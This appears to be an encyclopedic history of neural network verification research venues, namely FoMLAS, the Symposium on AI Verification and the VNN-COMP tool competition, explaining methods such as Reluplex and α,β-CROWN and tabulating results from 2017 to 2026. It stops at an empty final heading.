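# FoMLAS and the Symposium on AI Verification: research venues for proving properties of neural networks

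## Neural network verification and the first FoMLAS workshops, 2017 to 2019

FoMLAS, the Workshop on Formal Methods for ML-Enabled Autonomous Systems, was a yearly meeting about proving that systems with machine-learned parts behave as their designers intend. It ran from 2018 to 2023, and the Symposium on AI Verification (SAIV) has continued it since 2024. Much of the work at both is on formal verification of neural networks, which means proving mathematically that a trained network meets a stated property for every input in a given set.

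### The verification problem

A neural network is a function f that maps one list of numbers, such as sensor readings or pixel brightnesses, to another. The input passes through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by weights fixed in training, adds the results, and applies a non-linear operation to the sum. A very common operation is ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

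Before anyone can verify such a network, someone has to write down a property, which consists of a set X of inputs and a condition P on the outputs. The verification problem is to decide whether

f(x) satisfies P for every x in X.

A neural network verifier is a program that attempts this. Ideally it produces either a proof or a counterexample, which is an input x in X whose output f(x) breaks P. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) define the problem the same way and add that the conditions on inputs and outputs are usually linear, such as a lower and upper limit on each input.

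Testing runs f on a finite sample of X. A failed test is a counterexample, which disproves the property. Passed tests cannot prove it, because each one checks a single point and X typically contains infinitely many.

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved holds. It is complete if, given enough time, it decides every question of the kind it accepts. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound. Many useful verifiers are sound but incomplete. They compute rough outer bounds on the network's output and return "unknown" when those bounds are too loose to decide the question.

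Many machine-learning researchers came to the subject through local robustness. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that a classifier may label an image differently after changes too small for a person to notice. A classifier is locally robust at an input x₀, with radius δ, if it gives the same label to x₀ and to every x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ δ, meaning every input whose numbers each differ from those of x₀ by at most δ. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that training data alone cannot guarantee this, because the definition covers inputs that are not in the data. The definition also doesn't require the label to be correct, so a network that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign is still locally robust at that image if it makes the same mistake on every image within radius δ.

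*Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, a 2018 survey, dates the first attempts to verify neural networks, mostly for avionics, to the early 2000s. The case that became the field's oldest benchmark also came from avionics.

### Forty-five networks for avoiding collisions

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It takes the position and speed of a nearby aircraft and advises the drone whether to turn. Its developers had stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified avionics hardware, so they trained neural networks to replace it. The networks need less than 3 megabytes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) used an early prototype of these networks as its test case.

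The table has seven inputs. The developers fixed two of them at a few values each (nine for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, five for the previous advisory) and trained one network for every combination, which makes 45. Each network takes the remaining five inputs:

- the distance ρ to the intruder
- the angle θ at which the intruder lies, measured from the drone's heading
- the intruder's own heading ψ, relative to the drone's
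- the two speeds, v_own and v_int

Each network returns five scores, for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and the advice is the option with the lowest score. Each has 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers, which is tiny by today's standards.

Earlier certification work on the system had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for the networks, whose inputs vary continuously, because a wrong advisory can sit between any two of the tested points. They wrote down ten properties instead. Property 3 covers an intruder that is straight ahead and flying towards the drone, and requires that the network not answer "clear of conflict". With distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second, the input set X contains every input with

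1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960,

and P is the condition that the score for "clear of conflict" is not the lowest of the five.

At the speeds in this region, the two aircraft cover the 1800 feet between them in under a second, and even a strong turn, at 3 degrees per second, barely changes the drone's heading in that time. Property 3 is therefore a sanity check on a small part of the input space. Proving it is much weaker than proving that the aircraft miss each other, which Katz and colleagues suggested pursuing by combining their method with others.

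### How Reluplex works

Reluplex looks for a counterexample, which is a set of values that are consistent with the network and satisfy both the constraints that define X and the negation of P. If no such values exist, the property holds.

Most of this is easy because the weighted sums are linear equations and the limits are linear inequalities, and the simplex method has solved such systems for decades. Simplex keeps a trial value for every variable. It repairs one out-of-range variable at a time while keeping all the equations true, until every variable is within range or one cannot be repaired, which proves that there is no solution. The ReLUs are harder because max(0, z) is not linear. Reluplex ("ReLU with simplex") represents each ReLU as a pair of variables, one for the input and one for the output. It allows their values to be temporarily inconsistent with the ReLU, and repairs these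 mismatches as well as out-of-range variables.

Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has two hidden neurons and computes max(0, x) + max(0, −x), which equals x for inputs between 0 and 1. They ask whether an input in that range can give an output of at least 0.5. All variables start at 0.

1. The output is too low, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5.
2. The output must equal the sum of the two neurons' results, so it raises the first neuron's result to 0.5.
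3. That neuron now has 0 going in and 0.5 coming out, which no ReLU can do. Reluplex raises the incoming value to 0.5.
4. The incoming value must equal x, so x becomes 0.5.
5. The second neuron receives −x, so its incoming value becomes −0.5. Its result is still 0, which is what a ReLU gives for −0.5.

Everything is now consistent, and x = 0.5 is the answer. At no point did the program have to consider separate cases.

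A ReLU is either active, where its output equals its input, or inactive, where its output is 0. When Reluplex has repaired the same input-output pair five times, it splits the problem into one case for each state, and the neuron is linear in each case. If n ReLUs are undecided, meaning that their inputs could still be positive or negative, splitting on all of them produces up to 2ⁿ linear problems, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for n = 300.

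Reluplex avoids most of these cases by tightening the limits on variables as it goes. The known range of some variables restricts the range of others, and once a neuron's incoming value is certain to be positive or negative, its state is settled without a split. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs often settled all the rest. When Reluplex reaches a contradiction, it identifies the split that caused it and abandons everything that depends on that split. The search on property 8 went 69 splits deep, far short of 300.

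### What NP-completeness implies

Katz and colleagues also proved that the underlying problem, deciding whether a given ReLU network has an input that satisfies given linear constraints on its inputs and outputs, is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because it is easy to check a proposed input by running the network on it.

To show that it is as hard as anything in NP, they translated a standard hard problem, 3-SAT, into networks. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses, each of the form "q₁ or q₂ or q₃", and the task is to find true and false values that satisfy every clause. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU computes a clause:

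1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)).

This equals 1 if at least one q is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network adds up the clause values, and the output constraint requires the sum to equal the number of clauses. A few extra neurons keep each input close to 0 or 1. Any input that meets the constraints is then a solution of the original problem.

A complete verifier that is fast on every ReLU network would therefore also provide a fast method for every problem in NP, and few computer scientists believe such a method exists. The theorem concerns only the worst case. It doesn't establish how hard it is to verify trained networks, which aren't trained to resemble 3-SAT encodings, or at what size verification becomes difficult. It also doesn't rule out fast verifiers that are sound but sometimes answer "unknown".

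A counterexample is easy to check. For safety, however, the desired answer is that no counterexample exists, and as far as anyone knows, that claim has no short certificate in general.

### The original results

The ten properties apply to different numbers of networks, and some took days to check. The times below are totals over the networks that Reluplex settled.

| Property, in brief | Networks | Result | Hours |
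|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: "clear" scores at most 1500 | 45 | proved on 41, timed out on 4 | 110 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear" is never the worst option | 36 | counterexamples on 35, proved on 1 | 23 |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: not "clear" | 42 | proved | 7.8 |
| 4. Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly than the drone: not "clear" | 42 | proved | 3.5 |
| 5. Near intruder coming from the left: strong right | 1 | proved | 5.4 |
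| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear" | 1 | proved | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | timed out | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after weak left: "clear" or weak left | 1 | counterexample | 11 |
| 9. Nearby intruder after weak right: strong left | 1 | proved | 28 |
| 10. Faraway intruder: "clear" | 1 | proved | 5.5 |

This was a large step in 2017. Earlier dedicated tools had handled only networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. General-purpose solvers did badly even on much simpler problems about the ACAS Xu networks. The best of them, the commercial optimiser Gurobi, solved three of eight such problems with a limit of four hours each. Reluplex solved all eight, each in 93 seconds or less.

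The verifier found counterexamples to two properties. On property 8, the network deviated from the lookup table, as simulations had also shown, and the remedy was retraining. On property 2, the networks had a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory. This was acceptable, and the property was a bad description of what the engineers wanted. A verifier can only check a requirement as written, and this one sounded reasonable but was wrong for 35 of the 36 networks.

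Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness on one network, at five arbitrary inputs and five radii. Proof time rose steeply with the size of the region. At one input, a proof took 6 seconds for a radius of δ = 0.01 and about four hours for δ = 0.1. They also tried a global version, which compares two copies of the network over all inputs at once, but could prove it only for small networks.

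The method is sound and complete in theory, but the program used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds, because exact arithmetic was far too slow. It measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues state that this check raises confidence in the results but does not guarantee soundness. Verifiers also commonly treat the network as a function on real numbers, as Cordeiro and colleagues note, while the network itself runs in floating point, so a proof may not hold for the network as it runs.

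Reluplex's running times are now outdated. It took fifty hours on Property 6 of ACAS Xu alone. ACAS Xu was still a benchmark in 2025 at VNN-COMP, the field's yearly competition, where all the questions in a benchmark together may take at most six hours (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Reluplex still has descendants, such as *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), a framework for the convolutional networks common in image recognition.

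### The first two workshops

*Reluplex* appeared in 2017 at CAV, the Computer Aided Verification conference. By September, Chih-Hong Cheng of fortiss, a Bavarian state research institute, and Indranil Saha of the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur were forming a committee for a new workshop. Their starting point was self-driving cars, whose developers had moved to deep learning in the years after the DARPA Urban Challenge, a US contest for driverless vehicles.

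FoMLAS's *Call for Papers* gives the workshop three aims, each with its own questions. Explainability covers what is happening inside the algorithm. Predictability covers what the algorithm will do next and how well it generalises. Accountability covers the root cause of an accident and who is to blame. Only predictability can readily be expressed as a statement about every x in X. Accountability concerns one event that has already happened, and it is at least partly a legal matter.

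Cheng and Saha invited algorithms, tools and case studies, as well as conceptual work linking the three aims to existing research in logic and games. Their committee included Xiaowei Huang, co-author of a rival approach to local robustness that replaces the infinite neighbourhood of an input with a finite set of points. Katz and colleagues had objected that the approach's guarantees hold only if those points represent the neighbourhood correctly.

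The first FoMLAS was part of ETAPS, a group of European software conferences, which met in Thessaloniki in 2018. Later accounts get this wrong. *Editor's Preface* (Amir, Isac and colleagues, 2023) places every FoMLAS alongside CAV, but CAV's *Workshops* list for 2018 does not include it. The call for papers gives the date as 21 April 2018, but ETAPS scheduled the workshop for Friday 20 April, the day for workshops after the main conference.

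The move to CAV came in 2019, with new chairs: Guy Katz, by then at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and Nina Narodytska of VMware Research. Katz (2019), in *CFP*, dated the workshop 14 June in the subject line and 14 July in the text. July is right, since CAV's *Call for Workshops* set aside 13 and 14 July in New York. (The similarly named FMAS, a separate workshop on autonomous and robotic systems, met that year beside the Formal Methods conference.)

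Katz and Narodytska kept the three aims but listed more specific topics. These included formal specifications, logic-based solvers like Reluplex, mixed-integer programming (optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers), testing, statistical methods, and hybrid systems, which combine software with continuous physical motion. The list had one item on explainability and none on accountability. Katz and Narodytska also wanted the meeting to stay informal, and encouraged reports of unfinished work and talks on papers already published elsewhere.

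### The Stanford symposium

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) hosted a Spring Symposium on Verification of Neural Networks at Stanford from 25 to 27 March 2019. Seven of its eight listed organisers also served FoMLAS that summer as chairs or committee members. The organisers complained that results were appearing in several separate communities, including formal verification, security and AI. One of their stated objectives was to collect benchmarks that the whole field could share.

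The programme AAAI published gives a good idea of the field at the time. One session covered tools, including Sherlock and Marabou, whose team included all five people who wrote *Reluplex*. Two sessions covered closed-loop systems, in which a network's output changes the situation that produces its next input. Kyle Julian, who co-wrote *Reluplex*, presented work there with colleagues on checking collision-avoidance networks against approximations of safe regions, which addresses more directly than property 3 whether the aircraft miss each other.

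The symposium ended with an hour-long discussion of benchmark formats. Without a common format, each group could keep testing its own tool on its own networks, and nobody could tell which method was better. The VNN-COMP competition, first held in 2020, cites the symposium as its foundation.

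## The verification competition and the methods it favoured, 2020 to 2023

By the early 2020s researchers were publishing dozens of papers on neural network verification every year, often with a new benchmark for each new method. Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, point out that people may tune their own method to such a benchmark more carefully than competing methods, which makes the comparison unfair. Engineers who wanted to verify a network had little information to help them choose a tool.

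Taylor Johnson of Vanderbilt University and Changliu Liu of Carnegie Mellon University started VNN-COMP in 2020 so that neural network verification tools could be properly compared. Johnson (2020), in *VNN-COMP 2020 Call for Participation*, modelled it on two yearly contests from other parts of formal verification, SV-COMP for ordinary software and ARCH-COMP for hybrid systems. The first edition had no ranking because the field was so young. Eight teams ran their own tools on their own computers, which had from 4 to 40 processors and from 16 to 756 gigabytes of memory, so nobody could tell from the running times which tool was faster.

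That first contest was part of VNN20 (2020), an online workshop at CAV that was separate from FoMLAS. VNN20's organisers described FoMLAS as the broader of the two meetings, covering machine learning in autonomous systems generally. FoMLAS hosted the competition from 2021 to 2023.

### Rules and scoring

Since 2021, every verifier in the competition has had to read the network from an ONNX file and the property from a VNN-LIB file. ONNX is an open format that stores a trained network's layers and weights.

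Take a network with one input and two ReLUs that computes

y = ReLU(x) − 0.5 ReLU(2x),

and suppose that someone wants to prove y ≤ 0.25 for every x from −1 to 1. The VNN-LIB file would be:

```
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)
(assert (>= X_0 -1.0))
(assert (<= X_0 1.0))
(assert (>= Y_0 0.25))
```

X_0 is the network's first input and Y_0 its first output. The last line is the opposite of the property, because the file describes a counterexample. (Strictly, showing that none exists would prove y < 0.25, which is slightly more than necessary.)

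An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. Each benchmark has a six-hour limit, enough for 100 instances of 3.6 minutes each. The teams propose most of the benchmarks. Since 2022 outsiders have been able to propose them too, and Collins Aerospace contributed networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last. Teams may tune their tools on sample instances, but the organisers generate new ones for the final evaluation.

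The organisers run all the tools on Amazon's cloud. Each team chooses a machine with either a graphics processor (GPU) or many ordinary processors. In 2022, the main options all cost around three dollars an hour, according to *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* by Müller, Brix and colleagues (2022).

A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, and a timeout or an "unknown" earns none. The penalty for a wrong answer was 100 points in 2021 and 2022 and has been 150 since 2023. With the larger penalty, guessing raises a tool's expected score only if the guess is right more than about 94% of the time. The two fastest tools on each instance also received small bonuses until 2022.

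The organisers then scale the points:

benchmark score = 100 × (the tool's points) / (the best tool's points).

The sum of a tool's scores across all benchmarks decides its ranking. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023) report in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* that on the ACAS Xu benchmark, the tool nnenum settled all 186 instances, each in under two minutes. It earned 1,860 points and therefore a score of 100. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, gave 185 correct answers and one that counted as wrong, which left it with 1,700 points and a score of 91.4.

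Scaling the scores gives a small benchmark as much weight as a large one. In 2023 α,β-CROWN earned 100 points for 194 proofs about networks used in databases, and another 100 for 19 answers about power grids, where no other tool scored. Scaling also favours tools that can handle every benchmark. FastBATLLNN, which accepts only one type of network, tied for first place on the benchmark for that type but came last overall.

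Judging is difficult because nobody knows most of the correct answers in advance. In 2021 tools did not have to supply their counterexamples, so when they disagreed the organisers had to choose between a majority vote and a rule that penalised only a lone dissenter. Bak, Liu and Johnson (2021), in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*, report that third place depended partly on this choice, and they awarded it twice. Since 2022 a tool that reports a counterexample has had to supply it, and the organisers check it by running the network on it. A false proof is harder to detect, and it earns 10 points like a correct one if no tool finds a counterexample.

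### Entrants and winners

| Year | Held with | Teams | Scored benchmarks | Top places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | VNN20, online | 8 | 5 (unranked) | no ranking |
| 2021 | FoMLAS, online | 12 | 8 | α,β-CROWN; VeriNet; ERAN and OVAL |
| 2022 | FoMLAS, Haifa | 11 | 12 | α,β-CROWN; MN-BaB; VeriNet |
| 2023 | FoMLAS, Paris | 7 | 10 | α,β-CROWN; Marabou; PyRAT |

α,β-CROWN, which comes from a group of mostly American universities, won every ranked edition. By 2023 it was far ahead, with 930.9 points out of a possible 1,000 against 594.1 for Marabou.

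Marabou's second place is doubtful. It reported proofs for all 200 instances of a vision transformer benchmark, while α,β-CROWN reported 79. After the contest, the α,β-CROWN team found that Marabou's results there were unsound because Gurobi, which it relied on, could report that no solution existed when one should. Without the 100 points from this benchmark, Marabou would have come fourth. The contest was unlikely to catch the problem because the benchmark's designers had removed every instance for which they could find a counterexample.

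The number of entrants fell even as interest grew. Eighteen teams registered in 2022, but only eleven submitted a tool. In their review of the first three years, Brix and colleagues suspect that having to support so many kinds of network discourages newcomers.

The largest network in the contest grew from under a million parameters in 2020 to 138 million in 2022, but this exaggerates the progress. The 2022 network was VGG-16, an image classifier, and some of its properties let only one pixel vary, so far fewer ReLUs can change state. The vision transformers that were so difficult for α,β-CROWN in 2023 had fewer than 80,000 parameters. Their designers had already simplified them for verification, although they had also filtered out the easy instances. Because of choices like these, a tool's success rate in the contest is a poor estimate of how often it would succeed on an engineer's own network.

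### From interval bounds to branch and bound

α,β-CROWN computes limits on the network's output, and splits the problem into cases when the limits are too loose. The small network above is enough to show how. Its output is in fact always 0, because the two terms cancel when x is positive and both vanish when x is negative. So y ≤ 0.25 is true, and the only question is what it takes to prove it.

The method that needs the least computation passes intervals through the network. If x lies in [−1, 1], then ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1]. Since 2x lies in [−2, 2], ReLU(2x) lies in [0, 2]. Combining the largest first term with the smallest second term gives y ≤ 1 − 0 = 1. This bound is correct but useless here. The first term reaches 1 only at x = 1, where ReLU(2x) is 2, not 0. Interval bounds do not account for both neurons depending on the same x.

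CROWN keeps track of that dependence by using linear functions as bounds. If a ReLU's incoming value z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

The upper bound is the straight line between the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and the lower bound is a line through the origin. CROWN starts at the output and substitutes these bounds backwards, layer by layer, until only a linear function of the network's input is left. The maximum of that function over a range of inputs is easy to find.

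In the example, the upper bound on the first neuron is ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2. The second neuron has a negative weight, so an upper bound on y needs a lower bound on this neuron: ReLU(2x) ≥ 2αx. Together they give

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − αx = 0.5 + (0.5 − α)x,

and the maximum over x in [−1, 1] is 0.5 + |0.5 − α|.

Basic CROWN sets α to 0 or 1 by a simple rule. Both choices give y ≤ 1 here, which is no better than the interval bound. Its extension, α-CROWN, uses gradients to find the α that gives the tightest bound, much as in training a network. The best value here is α = 0.5, which gives y ≤ 0.5. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier remains sound whenever the optimisation stops.

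It still doesn't prove that y ≤ 0.25, and no other α would help, because at x = 0 the linear bounds allow the first ReLU to output 0.5 while the second outputs 0. Real networks have thousands of ReLUs, and the looseness accumulates from layer to layer. Bak and colleagues report results for two image classifiers when each pixel value can change by at most 2/255. On the classifier with 6,244 ReLUs, 54.8% of test images kept their correct label under attack, and basic CROWN proved local robustness for 26.9%. On the other, a deeper network with 14,436 ReLUs, the figures were 61.4% and 0.24%.

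Splitting the input range at x = 0 solves this. If x ≥ 0, both ReLUs are active, so y = x − 0.5 × 2x = 0. If x ≤ 0, both are inactive, so y = 0. The bound is now exact in each half, and since 0 is less than 0.25, the property is proved.

In branch and bound, the verifier creates two cases by splitting on an undecided ReLU or halving the range of an input. It bounds each case, discards those where the bound proves the property, and splits the rest again. For a ReLU network this must eventually end, but the number of cases can double with every level of splitting, as in Reluplex. Good bounds matter mainly because they let the verifier discard cases early.

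In the example, the split cuts the range of x in half. In a larger network, the condition that a hidden neuron's incoming value is positive usually cuts through the input space at an angle, so separate limits on each input cannot express it. Basic CROWN would therefore compute its bound over a region that includes inputs outside the case.

β-CROWN fixes this with a penalty term. Suppose the linear bound in some case is y ≤ 1 − x, where x again ranges from −1 to 1 and the split requires x ≥ 0. Over the full range the bound reaches 2, at x = −1, a point outside the case. But βx cannot be negative within the case for any β ≥ 0, so

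y ≤ 1 − x + βx

is valid there too. With β = 1 the right-hand side is 1 for every x, which is exactly the maximum of 1 − x over the inputs that do belong to the case. β-CROWN tunes a β for each split in the same way as the αs.

Suman Jana of Columbia University, one of the developers, explained in a talk at the 2022 Federated Logic Conference (FLoC), which included CAV and FoMLAS, that earlier verifiers often called a linear programming solver for each case, which is slow. The α and β calculations don't need a solver, and a GPU can do them for many cases at once. All the teams used ordinary processors in 2020, but by 2022 the top three all used GPUs and branch and bound.

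The top two entries in 2022 also added constraints that link several neurons. In the example, one such constraint, ReLU(x) − 0.5 ReLU(2x) ≤ 0, would prove the property without any split. Useful constraints are hard to find because the number of possible combinations is enormous.

### Reachable sets and logical search

Set-based reachability passes the whole set of inputs through the network and computes the set of outputs they can reach. In the example, the values entering the two ReLUs are (x, 2x), which form a line segment from (−1, −2) to (1, 2). The ReLUs collapse the negative half to the point (0, 0) and leave the other half unchanged. Every point in the resulting set gives y = 0.

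nnenum and NNV, two tools of this type, represent the sets as "stars", which consist of a centre, some directions and linear constraints on how far a point may lie along each direction. An exact calculation has to cut a set in two at each undecided ReLU, so it has the same problem with doubling as branch and bound. The tools can avoid this with a single larger set, at the price of looser results. An advantage of the exact version is that NNV can return the complete set of counterexamples. nnenum's perfect result on ACAS Xu, whose networks have only five inputs, shows how well the approach can work on small problems, but it entered only six of the ten benchmarks in 2023 and came fifth.

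Marabou descends from Reluplex and follows the approach of SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers, which combine a logical search over cases with arithmetic checks. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, also borrows from these solvers, using a technique called clause learning. If it finds, for example, that two neurons cannot both be active, it records this as a rule and skips every later case that would break it. Plain branch and bound might have to rule out the same combination again in many cases.

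The tools share methods. Marabou used DeepPoly in 2021 to tighten its bounds before searching, and nnenum added similar bounds in 2023. DeepPoly is mathematically the same as CROWN, and researchers developed the two at about the same time. Brix and colleagues conclude from the 2023 contest that the best tools seem to be converging on linear bounds, branch and bound and GPUs. That description fits the winner better than it fits Marabou and PyRAT, which came second and third and ran without a GPU.

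### FoMLAS moves online, then to Haifa and Paris

The pandemic moved FoMLAS online in 2020 and 2021. Aws Albarghouthi joined Katz and Narodytska as an organiser in 2021. That year's edition, the *4th Workshop on Formal Methods for ML-Enabled Autonomous Systems (FoMLAS)*, kept the three original aims, and recordings of the talks are available online.

In 2022 the workshop met in person in Haifa and expanded to two days, 31 July and 1 August. The competition took up one session, and much of the rest of the programme concerned questions the competition doesn't score. Youcheng Sun presented a way to check that an attacker has not planted a hidden trigger in a network through its training data. Omri Isac addressed how to trust a verifier's report that no counterexample exists. Isac and colleagues extended Marabou to output a proof that a separate program can check. On collision-avoidance networks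 this worked in almost all cases and added little to the running time.

The papers from Haifa appeared in a joint volume with a workshop on numerical software, but the following year's meeting, in Paris on 17 and 18 July 2023, had its own proceedings. Amir and colleagues accepted 14 papers for the programme, and six of them appeared with a tutorial in FoMLAS's 82-page *Proceedings of the 6th Workshop on Formal Methods for ML-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023). Three of the seven articles deal with how to state a useful property, a problem that faster verifiers don't solve.

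The tutorial was on Vehicle, a specification language by Matthew Daggitt, Wen Kokke, Ekaterina Komendantskaya and others. An engineer may need the same property three times: to train the network towards it, to verify the trained network, and to use the result in a proof about a larger system. Each step normally requires a different format, and a mistake in translation would mean verifying the wrong property. With Vehicle, the engineer writes the property once and a compiler produces all three versions. The VNN-LIB files for ACAS Xu contain rescaled numbers because the networks take those as input, but in Vehicle the engineer can write the distance in feet and define the rescaling separately.

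Stefano Demarchi, Dario Guidotti, Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella described VNN-LIB and a supporting tool called CoCoNet. VNN-LIB is a subset of SMT-LIB, the language of SMT solvers, and its small size makes it easy to read but limits what it can express. For example, it had no sines or cosines, so the proposers of the power-grid benchmark built the part of their property that needed them into the network as extra layers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) write in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the format also had no precise grammar, so tools differed slightly in what they accepted until a new version replaced it.

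ANTONIO, by Marco Casadio and colleagues, is a Python library for verifying text classifiers. It followed Casadio's report at FLoC 2022 that a verifier could prove nothing useful about such a classifier, even though a straight boundary almost separated the classes. Part of the difficulty is that local robustness suits images better than text. Every small change to an image's pixels gives another image. A sentence, however, reaches the classifier as an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from it. Most points close to an embedding do not correspond to any sentence, so a small region around it may contain only the original sentence, while a large one may include sentences with a different meaning.

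ANTONIO therefore generates variants of a sentence, such as ones with typing errors or changed words, computes their embeddings, and draws a box around them. A verifier such as Marabou or ERAN then tries to prove that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box. Casadio and colleagues tested this on a collection of ways people ask a chatbot whether it is a robot, a question that some laws require it to answer truthfully.

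This work led to safeNLP, a benchmark that joined VNN-COMP in 2024 and was still in use in 2026. Its tools verify a tiny classifier with about 4,000 parameters, which takes an embedding of 30 numbers as input. Nobody verifies the much larger language model that produces the embeddings. A proof therefore covers every point in the box of embeddings, but it cannot guarantee that the language model will place a new rewording of the question inside that box.

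## The Symposium on AI Verification, 2024 to 2026

FoMLAS met for the last time at CAV in Paris in July 2023, alongside WOLVERINE, a smaller workshop that ran from 2021 to 2023 and focused on discussion. WOLVERINE's *Workshop on Open Problems in Learning and Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) reports that about 30 people attended each session. After the talks, they split into round tables on subjects such as program synthesis, safe reinforcement learning and shielding, in which a monitor blocks a learned controller's unsafe actions.

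The organisers had promised to bring WOLVERINE back in 2024. Instead, FoMLAS and WOLVERINE merged into SAIV, which first met in Montreal on 22 and 23 July 2024. SAIV kept the refereed papers and the competition from FoMLAS and the round tables from WOLVERINE. In 2025 the round tables followed the invited talks, which included one by Nora Ammann of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency.

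SAIV's edition numbers are confusing. The organisers called the Montreal meeting the seventh, which continues the count from the six FoMLAS workshops, but it was the first whose proceedings Springer published, and Springer started again from one. The 2025 meeting in Zagreb is therefore the "Second" symposium on the title page of its proceedings and the "8th" in the preface. The 2026 meeting in Lisbon is both the ninth and the third. (dblp's *1st AI Verification 2014*, a listing of the first volume, also gets the year wrong by a decade.)

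Seven people chaired the 2024 meeting: Katz and Narodytska from FoMLAS, Taylor Johnson from VNN-COMP, Guy Avni, Mirco Giacobbe, Anna Lukina and Christian Schilling. Giacobbe and Lukina (2026) report in *Preface* that they accepted 13 of 28 submissions for 2025: eight regular papers, four extended abstracts and a case study. Avni and Schilling chaired the 2026 meeting, for which Schweitzer Online's *AI Verification* lists 34 submissions and 17 full papers. The 2025 and 2026 volumes also contain four short papers each from VNN-COMP.

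### Two directions of research

SAIV has a wider scope than FoMLAS had. One of its two themes, formal methods for AI, continues the older workshop's work. In the first volume, for example, Ali ArjomandBigdeli, Andrew Mata and Stanley Bak verified systems with neural controllers by replacing the network with a set of simple linear models. This is safe only if the network stays within a known margin of each model, which must also be verified. That check became a VNN-COMP benchmark, LinearizeNN, which uses a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway.

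The other theme, AI for formal methods, uses machine learning to help prove properties of ordinary programs. Ziyan Luo and Xujie Si's paper in the same volume combines learning with symbolic reasoning to solve constrained Horn clauses, a logical form that can express many questions about software. Another paper, *Clover*, is about generating code that a computer can verify.

### VNN-COMP from 2024 to 2026

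VNN-COMP now has two tracks. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the teams vote for it, and any other benchmark with at least one vote goes into the extended track (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*).

In 2025 there were 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. Eight teams entered, but one withdrew during the evaluation. The 2025 scores below are for the regular track, where the maximum was 1,600.

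| Tool | 2024 place | 2025 place | 2025 score | 2026 place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 | 1566.9 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | – | 2 |
| PyRAT | 2 | 3 | 1228.4 | 3 |
| NeuralSAT | 8 | 2 | 1430.2 | 4 |
| NNV | 5 | 5 | 796.4 | 5 |
| CORA | 7 | 4 | 987.2 | 6 |
| nnenum | 4 | 6 | 740.3 | 11 |
| SobolBox | – | 7 | 593.3 | 12 |
| Marabou | 3 | – | – | – |
| NeVer2 | 6 | – | – | – |

α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 of the 2,699 regular instances in 2025, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. All 124 that it left open concerned image classifiers. Most of these came from two benchmarks, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, whose networks have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters and whose designers had removed the images that basic CROWN could already verify.

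The networks in the contest still range from 13,000 parameters for ACAS Xu (and fewer in some artificial benchmarks) to 138 million for VGG-16. α,β-CROWN settled all 18 VGG-16 instances, 17 of them with proofs, though some instances let only one pixel change. The MetaRoom benchmark also tests a narrow property. Its classifiers, which have up to 7.4 million parameters, recognise objects in a room, and their answer must stay the same after a camera movement of roughly a hundredth of a millimetre or a four-thousandth of a degree.

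A network's size is also a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. Five of the seven tools gave correct answers every time on a set of 32 networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs. On the much smaller vision transformers, α,β-CROWN solved 125 of 200 instances, up from 79 in 2023.

In 2026 the field grew to 13 tools, entered by eleven teams, according to Ladner and colleagues. Vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University made in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, unexpectedly came second. It combines most of the methods that earlier tools had used separately, including bound propagation, star sets and branch and bound on a GPU. Their laboratory's older tool, nnenum, came eleventh.

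SuperSimple, which Konstantin Kaulen built as a baseline, ranked two places above nnenum. It searches for a counterexample, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops without an answer if neither is enough. It never splits a problem into cases. Kaulen wanted to see how well a user without expertise or a large computer could do, and to identify benchmarks that have become too easy to be useful.

### Faster branch and bound

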